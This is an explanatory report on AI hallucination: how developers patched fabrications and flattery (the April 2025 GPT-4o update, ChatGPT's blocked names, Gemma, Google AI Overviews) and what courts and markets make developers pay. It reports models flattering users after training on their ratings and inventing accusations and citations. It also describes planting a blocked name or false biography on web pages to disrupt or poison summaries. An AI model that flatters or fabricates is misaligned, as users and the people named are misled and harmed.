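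Adding search or a source check takes more engineering. In the system that Google describes, the model receives extracts from ranked search results and may run related searches. Before the answer appears, automated checks compare it with web results, data feeds and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Such a system can replace an invented answer with a true one if a good page exists, but the model may also rely on a bad page or misread a good one. Google made more than a dozen changes to its search summaries within weeks of their first public errors. A developer without an existing search engine to build on would presumably need longer.

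Retraining is the slowest repair and the only one that changes the model itself. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. For each update, staff test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them in one model. Retraining can remove a fabrication permanently, but the combined changes can also produce a fault that didn't appear when each was tested alone, as happened in April 2025.

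### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. One of the changes in the update added an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

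Before release, the model did well on the stored test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name flattery as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable user figures more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model. A week later, it said this had been "the wrong call".

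The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because one of its measures, thumbs-up ratings, had also helped to train the model. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and then do well in a test that counts the same kind of rating. Fabrications that users don't recognise could get through in the same way.

OpenAI began the rollback three days after finishing the release. Staff had monitored early usage and internal signals over the weekend, including user feedback, so the alarm came from both inside and outside the company. On Sunday night, OpenAI gave the model new instructions to limit the harm quickly, but it still went ahead with the full rollback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of a bad update reached a very large audience.

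OpenAI promised to add flattery tests to its release process and to block launches on testers' judgement even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early test phase in which users could give direct feedback. Flattery fell sharply in later A/B tests of GPT-5, which suggests that the fault did not simply return. But those tests involved a different model, and OpenAI published no comparable figure for the version it restored.

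### Names that ChatGPT would not write

In March 2023, ChatGPT falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower in the case. He threatened to sue, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI eventually agreed to filter out the false statements by blocking his name.

Around the same time, ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. According to his account, quoted by 404 Media, ChatGPT placed the harassment on a trip that never happened, put him on a faculty where he had never taught, and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. The invented source made the claim more convincing, much as invented statistics misled the human judges in the study by Wen and colleagues.

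The public learned about the blocks more than a year later, when people noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Others soon found more blocked names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six: Hood, Turley, Mayer, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Whatever the context, ChatGPT would stop with an error message or reply that it was unable to produce a response, so a student who asked about the published work of Zittrain, another law professor, would have got no answer.

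The reason for the blocks is partly inferred. Benj Edwards of *Ars Technica* traced them to a filter that OpenAI created in April 2023 after settling with Hood. Techdirt objected that his reporting added little to other people's speculation. Edwards replied in the comments on Techdirt's article that the filter was known to be there to stop ChatGPT from making up false information about people. This explanation is well supported for Hood and plausible for Turley, but weaker for the others. OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer" but kept the other five names blocked, so the Mayer block may have been a mistake.

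If Edwards's date is right, OpenAI took about a month to block Hood's name, and the block was still there 20 months later. It was hard to get round; according to TechSpot, typing a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it didn't work. But Willison (2024) notes that the block affected only the consumer apps. Companies that used OpenAI's models through its API (the connection for other programs) had no such filter, so their products could still have repeated the false stories.

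By late 2024 ChatGPT ran on newer models, which may have had better information about Hood or may have learned to decline such questions. Nobody seems to have published a test of either possibility. Users of the app couldn't find out, because the filter blocked true and false answers alike. A filter like this can therefore stay in place after the model has stopped making the error.

Blocking names may also create a weakness. *Incident 855*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, raises the possibility of deliberate abuse. For example, someone might put a blocked name on a web page to make ChatGPT break off while summarising it.

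### Gemma and the senator

Gemma is a family of Google models that anyone can download. Google also offered it in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn reported that Gemma had invented a story when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. According to BusinessGhana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, Gemma set the story in a 1987 state senate campaign, though her campaign was in 1998. It also supplied links to supposed news articles as evidence, but they led to error pages and unrelated articles.

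Blackburn published her letter to Google on Friday 31 October. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Google did not mention her in the announcement, but said that people who weren't developers had been using AI Studio to ask Gemma factual questions, and that it was removing the model to prevent this confusion. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that Gemma was not "meant for factual assistance or for consumers to use".

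Google left the model unchanged. Developers could still use it through the API, and people who had downloaded it kept their copies. Removing Gemma from AI Studio probably stopped some members of the public from relying on it for facts, which was Google's stated purpose. The removal also disrupted legitimate work, and Google did not tell VentureBeat whether developers would keep their existing AI Studio projects.

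Three weeks later, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) published parts of a second letter. By Blackburn's account, Google had replied that hallucinations were unavoidable in all large language models and that the removal was a sufficient remedy. She argued that Google could prevent invented accusations, because Gemini, its main assistant, did not make any when asked the same question.

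Both arguments go too far. Errors may be unavoidable in a model that always answers, but Gemma could have responded that it had no information about such an accusation. Gemini's better answer shows that Google had a product without this particular fault, but one question can't show whether the cause was greater knowledge, a search, or a block that made Gemini decline. Some versions of Gemma are small enough to run on a phone, and a developer can't necessarily give such a model the same knowledge or search tools. The developer could still train it to abstain more often.

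Gemma returned to AI Studio within about five months. The Next Web (2026) reports that Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 and made the two larger versions available there. By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. No published test seems to show whether Gemma 4 still invents the story about Blackburn. Older copies also remain in use, and Google can't control them.

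### AI Overviews in 2024

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above some search results. In May 2024 Google made them available to everyone in the United States, and within days people were sharing absurd examples on social media. One summary recommended eating rocks, and another suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

In *AI Overviews*, its explanation of the errors, Google attributes them mostly to bad sources and misreading. Few web pages seriously discuss how many rocks to eat, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website, and the summary linked to that page. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars.

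Google had tested the feature before launch with samples of typical queries and a share of live traffic. Almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, so the samples of typical queries were unlikely to include that question. OpenAI's samples of production traffic are also likely to miss rare questions.

Google said it doesn't simply fix queries one by one. Its changes included better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and forum posts, and tighter limits on when summaries appear, with further refinements for health. These general repairs probably removed many errors that nobody had reported. Google also took down individual summaries that violated its content policies.

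Google published two measurements, but neither gives an error rate. It said the summaries were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older search feature, without giving a figure for either. It also found a policy violation for fewer than one in every seven million unique queries that produced a summary. That count covers harmful or obscene content, so it would not include an ordinary wrong date.

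### Liver tests in January 2026

The next widely reported correction concerned health. In *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, Gregory (2026) reports that an investigation by *The Guardian* found false and misleading medical advice in AI Overviews. Experts called a summary about liver function tests "dangerous" and "alarming". It gave normal ranges without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so a patient could have mistaken an abnormal result for a normal one. The figures may have come from real pages, in which case the summary was a dangerous simplification, not a fabrication.

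After the newspaper presented its findings, Google removed the summaries for two questions about the normal range for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Two days after the removal became public, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced a summary. But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded versions of the questions could still bring one up. Google would not comment on individual removals, saying only that it acts when summaries lack context or break its policies.

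Google's response looks very much like fixing queries one by one. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed summaries only for the phrases *The Guardian* had flagged, not for health searches as a whole. The block was much easier to avoid than ChatGPT's name filter because users can ask about a liver test in many ways. OpenAI's filter acted on the reply, where Hood's name would appear however the user worded the question.

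Even a careful reader would struggle to tell whether the fault had gone. Southern notes in *Search Engine Journal* that the same query can produce different summaries at different times, so a correct summary doesn't prove that the error won't come back.

### AI Overviews after the patches

AI Overviews seem to have improved since late 2025. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports an analysis by *The New York Times* and the start-up Oumi, in which the share of correct answers rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026. The liver patch can't have caused this rise, because it removed two liver queries and the analysis used questions from SimpleQA. A newer model in Google Search is a more likely reason.

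Search Engine Land calculates that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong, assuming that each of more than five trillion searches a year produces a summary. WashU (2026) ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026, and only 13.7% produced one. At that rate, the estimate falls to about seven million an hour. Even this may be too high because, according to The Decoder, SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because at least one model had failed them.

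The same audit tested Google's source check more directly and found it far from complete. In 2024, Google said it had built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results support. WashU checked 98,020 claims against the pages the summaries cited, and about 11% had no support there or contradicted them. The figures imply about 13 claims per summary, so an average summary had one or two unsupported or contradicted claims. Some of these may still be true, since a claim can be right without appearing on the cited page.

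Limits on when summaries appear also seem to vary by subject. In the audit, summaries appeared for 7.5% of political searches and 39.9% of science searches. This fits Google's statement that it tries to keep summaries away from hard news. The way people phrase searches on each subject may also explain some of the difference, since nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions produced a summary.

Bad sources are also still a problem. In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Dupré (2026) reports FBI allegations that an Oregon man planted false information that AI Overviews repeated, so that women would believe he was a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. Google's 2024 changes reduced its use of satire and forum jokes, but they may not stop a false biography written to look serious.

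### Who raised the alarm, and what the developer did

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Repair | Scope of the repair | Figures from the developer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's accusations, 2023 | The people accused | Name filter | Specific | None known |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Social media users | More than a dozen changes | Mostly general | Policy violations, but no error rate |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI staff and users | New instructions, then rollback | General | Flattery in a later model |
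| Gemma, 2025 | A senator | Removal from AI Studio | Whole model, on one website | None known |
| Liver tests, 2026 | A newspaper | Summaries removed for two queries | Specific | None known |

In all four cases about false or misleading information, people outside the developer raised the problem. Developers may find such faults themselves more often than these cases suggest. If OpenAI's testers catch an invented accusation before release and retrain the model, no victim complains and no newspaper reports it. Successful repairs after release also attract little notice, so these cases probably make patches look less effective than they are.

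The complainants also had unusual influence: a mayor, a law professor, a senator and a national newspaper. Social media gave ordinary users similar influence in 2024, but mainly because the answers were funny. A criminal conviction that a model invents for a little-known person is neither funny nor newsworthy, and that person may never learn of it. Audits that track repeated errors across many prompts can help, but they usually cover public subjects, not private people.

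Companies seem to have acted faster when the repair was easy and the person complaining was influential. ChatGPT and Gemma both made false accusations of serious crimes, but OpenAI took about a month to act for Hood, while Google acted within hours for Blackburn, so seriousness alone can't explain the difference. Removing Gemma from a website for developers was easy for Google, and companies may also have become quicker to respond between 2023 and 2025. Legal threats may have mattered too. Hood made one, and *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for false AI Overviews in June 2026.

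The narrowest repairs followed complaints about a particular person or query. They addressed the complaint but are not evidence that the model became less likely to invent something similar about someone else. Google's general changes in 2024 were broader, but they didn't prevent the health errors of 2026, even though health was one of the areas Google had tightened.

Google probably has figures that show how much its repairs help. The document reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable describes automated tests, run before and after each model update, that check whether sources support individual claims, but it doesn't include the results.

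## Legal and market records: who pays for a fabrication

Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI before it blocked his name, so legal risk may have prompted that fix. But developers seem to face such threats rarely. When a fabrication comes before a court, the person who relied on it usually pays.

### Court filings with invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about material that AI models made up, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. The database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed a download of the database. An entry normally means a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, but Charlotin also includes some cases in which nobody confirmed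 the use of AI.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is an early and typical example. Two lawyers suing an airline for a client used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. OpenAI was not a party to the case, so the court did not consider its responsibility.

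In 28 of the 50 most recent entries that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, the person who relied on AI had no lawyer. None of these 28 entries records a monetary penalty, and most list a warning or no sanction. Another 18 involve lawyers, and half of those record a sum of money, usually between $1,000 and $2,500. The rest involve judges, a prosecutor, an arbitrator and one unidentified person. None of the 50 entries records a payment by the company that made the model.

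Large penalties are rare. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in a family dispute over an Oregon winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the briefs in that case contained 15 fake citations and eight fabricated quotations, and that the court sanctioned the client as well as the lawyers. The lawyers had also deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases were meant to support, which the court called a coverup.

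Courts do not seem to be fining a growing share of offenders. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US cases (19%) from 2025 and 58 of 668 (9%) from 2026 up to late July. People without lawyers made up about 60% of the cases in both years, so a change in their share doesn't explain the fall. Some of the 2026 cases may still lead to fines, which would narrow the gap. Langham describes courts as losing patience, which may be true for the worst offenders, but these figures don't show it in general.

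The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Eugene Volokh, a law professor quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should* (2026), suspects that thousands of fabrications have escaped notice. In the custody case the article describes, one lawyer cited two invented decisions. The opposing law firm then repeated them in a draft order, which a judge signed.

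These penalties give lawyers a reason to check citations, but they influence developers only if lawyers switch to more reliable tools. The records offer little help in choosing one. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers named the tool. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 mentioned Claude, but that difference may only mean that ChatGPT has more users.

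Courts also treat the risk as common knowledge. In May 2026, a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 for a brief containing seven false or misrepresented quotations, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports. The judge wrote, "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." A law clerk had caught other invented quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer had asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

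### Deloitte's refund

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay the Australian government the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 for a report on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service.

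As in the court cases, the professional who delivered the work paid for the error. There is no public sign that OpenAI or Microsoft contributed to the refund. But Deloitte is a much larger customer than a single lawyer and could demand better terms or a more reliable product, though it isn't publicly known whether Deloitte did so.

### Walters v. OpenAI: the value of a warning

People harmed by a false answer have sometimes sued the developer. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. According to the ABA Journal, Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him on 19 May 2025, finding neither negligence nor actual malice (knowing that a statement is false, or recklessly disregarding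 whether it is).

Cason held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasons. The journalist had seen repeated warnings about mistakes, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The lawsuit he had asked about was also too recent to be in the model's training data. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that the journalist admitted he had not believed the answer.

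Under this reasoning, a developer that warns its users gets the same protection whether its model guesses often or rarely. A reputation for inventing things even strengthens the defence, because it gives readers another reason to doubt the model. In both the Louisiana lawyer's case and OpenAI's, the court thought the user should have known better, so the lawyer lost and OpenAI won.

Walters, however, wasn't the user. A warning on ChatGPT's screen can protect the person reading it, but not someone named in the answer if the reader believes the answer anyway. The ruling depended partly on the journalist's disbelief, so a plaintiff whose employer or customers had believed a false accusation would have a stronger case.

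Cason's ruling on negligence leaves more room for future claims. She wrote that Walters had no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says it defeated the negligence claim by pointing to the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations and warn users. A later plaintiff could argue that the defendant should have used a method that other developers use, such as rewarding a model for abstaining. If courts agreed, a developer would need to do more than warn users. The decision came from a state trial court, so other courts are free to disagree.

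### Moffatt v. Air Canada: the deployer pays

A company that puts a chatbot on its own website, called a deployer, may owe its customers more than a developer owes the public. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

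Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's reply included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

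The link served much like a disclaimer, but the airline was still liable. If the chatbot had said that it couldn't answer and given only the link, Moffatt would have had no false statement to rely on. The decision therefore gives deployers a reason to prefer abstention when a customer might act on a wrong answer. The award was small, but other customers could bring the same claim.

*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI hallucinations, lists the incident as one of their consequences. However, the tribunal did not establish how the chatbot worked, so the error may have come from a badly written script. The cause made no difference to the customer's claim, but it matters more for the developer of a language model. Such rulings affect the developer only if deployers choose a more cautious product or make the developer share the loss.

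### Accuracy under European data law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that isn't. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI under this rule in April 2024, because ChatGPT repeatedly got a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but couldn't correct the date.

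noyb's second complaint, in March 2025, was far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The invented story included his real home town and the right number and sex of his children.

noyb argues that a small notice about possible mistakes can't make false personal data lawful. If regulators agree, the rule would reward abstention very directly, because "I don't know" contains no inaccurate data about anyone. It would apply to ordinary people as well as famous ones, and they wouldn't have to prove that a reader had believed the falsehood. The GDPR also allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of its basic principles. But a complaint isn't a ruling, and a regulator might accept a name filter as a sufficient remedy.

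### Suits against Google and Meta

American plaintiffs have also sued over false accusations. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after an AI Overview included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the claim. Walters's case was weaker on this point because the only known reader didn't believe the answer.

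Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta the same year because its assistant had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its models, which is a different problem from their general tendency to guess. The settlement left no ruling on whether a warning would have protected Meta. Starbuck then sued Google over other false accusations.

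### The Munich judgment

The clearest ruling against a developer so far came from a regional court in Munich on 28 May 2026. Two publishing companies had found that Google's AI Overviews linked them to scams. A search for one company's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced a summary beginning with "Yes". It tied the publishers to unrelated firms and accused them of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), none of the linked pages connected the publishers to those firms. The first source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

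Google argued that it was only passing on what other websites said, and that a search engine becomes liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court disagreed. It treated the summary as Google's own statement because the summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Under the German rule it applied, a court can order a company to stop making such a statement even if the company was not at fault. Google's general efforts to reduce errors therefore could not defeat the claim, although OpenAI's had helped it win in Georgia.

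Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared these users with people who read only a newspaper's front page. The summary made sense on its own and carried no notice that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check it. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if people had to check every link. This is a commercial problem for any developer that relies on disclaimers, because people have less reason to want an answer if a warning has convinced them not to believe it.

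The court left open whether a prominent warning would have changed the result, but it said that Google could compare each summary with the pages behind it and had failed to do so even after the publishers complained. The publishers first wrote on 2 February and then used Google's online form. Google asked for more information on 24 February. At some point before the judgment, the summaries improved and included a note not to confuse one of the publishers with the dubious firm.

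The court issued an injunction with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but the publishers did not win damages. Google can avoid the fine by keeping these accusations out of its summaries, so the ruling encourages narrow repairs unless many more people sue. Google says it will appeal, according to Security Management. If higher courts uphold the judgment, a developer that shows summaries in Germany would have good reason to withhold any claim its sources don't support.

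| Claim | Outcome | Would a warning to users protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | OpenAI won | Yes, it was central to the ruling |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The airline paid | Probably not, since a link to the correct policy didn't |
| noyb's complaints | Complaints, not rulings | No, if regulators accept noyb's argument |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Injunction, subject to appeal | Unclear, because the summary had no warning |

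Abstaining would have prevented all four disputes. *Walters* is the only case whose reasoning would let the company do equally well by warning users while its model continued to guess.

### Would users leave?

A model that abstains may cost its developer more than it saves in legal trouble. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues this in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. He accepts that models would hallucinate less if they answered only above a confidence threshold, but expects users to dislike the result. According to Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Xing thinks people would soon get frustrated and leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" even 30% of the time.

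Honest abstention probably wouldn't require an assistant to decline anything close to 30% of all requests, though Xing may be right about an assistant that did. Many requests are for emails, summaries or code, where the assistant seldom needs to say "I don't know". Suppose one message in 20 asks for an obscure fact, and the assistant declines 60% of those, which is between the 52% and 63% published for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. It would then abstain in 3% of replies. The share of obscure questions is a guess, but the example shows why an abstention rate from a difficult test shouldn't be applied to all use.

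Xing offers no data on how many users would leave, and no published study seems to measure this. Experiments on trust show that users can learn to value honest expressions of uncertainty, but none followed paying customers. A developer could find out by giving two groups of users assistants that differ only in how often they abstain, then comparing how many in each group still used the product six months later. A shorter test would favour guessing, because users need time to discover false answers.

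The figures would also depend on competition. If one assistant abstains while its rivals always answer, some impatient users will switch. They would gain less by switching if all the major assistants abstained at similar rates, so each developer has a reason to wait for the others to start abstaining, even if all of them would prefer a market with less fabrication.

### Buyers who need correct answers

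Some customers find fabrications useful. Shane Orlick, then president of the marketing software company Jasper, called hallucinations "an added bonus" because they gave customers new ideas (Fortune, 2023). Someone writing a slogan loses little from a false statement they never meant to publish.

Lawyers, doctors and financial advisers have more to lose, so they should be willing to pay for reliability, and sellers expect them to be. OpenAI advertised lower rates of false claims in medicine, law and finance for GPT-5.5 Instant, and Charlotin now offers an automated tool that checks legal references. But neither the advertising nor the tool shows how many customers paid more, or changed supplier, because of a lower error rate.

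Law provides some evidence that demand alone hasn't solved the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that search for documents before answering. Those rates are for older versions, and The Straits Times reports that specialised tools appear to be more reliable than general chatbots. Even so, Vaquill counted roughly 30 to 40 US entries that name a product sold to lawyers. In one, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool from Thomson Reuters, which also runs the legal research service Westlaw. The appeals court warned that the risk remains even with trusted suppliers.

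One likely reason is that buyers can't easily measure what they are paying for. A law firm can quickly compare two tools' prices, but comparing their fabrication rates would mean checking hundreds of citations. AA-Omniscience and HalluHard show that the ranking can also depend on the kind of question. If buyers can't tell which tool is more reliable, its supplier will struggle to charge more for it. A supplier could solve this by promising a refund for every invented citation, since it would then lose money whenever its claims about reliability were wrong.

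### When an extra check pays

Xing's other argument, in Stuff's reprint of his essay, is that computing costs favour fast, overconfident answers. A model has to do more work to decide whether it is sure enough to answer. The safeguard tested by Kalai and colleagues, for example, needs three calls to the model instead of one. Xing expects this extra work to remain relatively large even as computing gets cheaper.

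Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on who bears the loss from a false answer. Let

- k be the cost of the check per query
- p be the probability that the answer is false
- d be the share of false answers that the check catches
- L be the average loss from a false answer
- s be the share of that loss that falls on the developer

The check saves the developer money when

s × d × p × L > k

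Suppose that a call to the model costs 0.2 cents, so two extra calls cost 0.4 cents. One answer in 50 is false, the check catches half of those, and each false answer causes an average loss of $2. These numbers are invented, but they make the effect of s easy to see:

| Who bears the loss | Developer's saving per query | Cost of the check | Developer's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 2.0 cents | 0.4 cents | Gains 1.6 cents |
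| Mostly the user, with 5% on the developer | 0.1 cents | 0.4 cents | Loses 0.3 cents |
| The user | 0 | 0.4 cents | Loses 0.4 cents |

Over a billion queries, the check would cost $4 million and prevent $20 million of losses. A developer would save money by adding the check only if it had to bear more than 20% of those losses. Refunds, lawsuits and cancelled subscriptions all raise the developer's share, and a ruling like the one in *Walters* lowers it.

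The check also withholds some correct answers. If it withheld one correct answer in 100, and each was worth 50 cents to the user, that would add about half a cent to the cost. The check would still be worthwhile, but by a smaller margin.

Cheaper computing changes the result more than Xing suggests. The safeguard will always need its extra calls, but those calls would cost less, while the loss from a false answer wouldn't fall. If a call cost a tenth as much, the developer would break even at a share of 2% instead of 20%, ignoring the withheld answers. The developer could also save money by checking only the riskier requests, such as those for legal citations or drug doses.

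The same arithmetic helps explain why lawyers keep filing invented cases. Suppose checking a citation by hand takes ten minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so each check costs $50. If one citation in 50 is false, one false citation in 100 leads to a fine, and the fine is $3,000, the expected fine for leaving a citation unchecked is 60 cents. Skipping the check is still unwise because it risks harming the client and the lawyer's reputation, but the fine alone gives a busy lawyer little reason to check.

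In this example, the user bears the loss even though checking costs the user $50 and the developer less than a cent. Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of law, argued that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Here that would be the developer for the half of the errors its check can catch. The check would miss the rest, but a lawyer who looked up every case would find nearly all the invented ones, so there is a good argument for holding both responsible.
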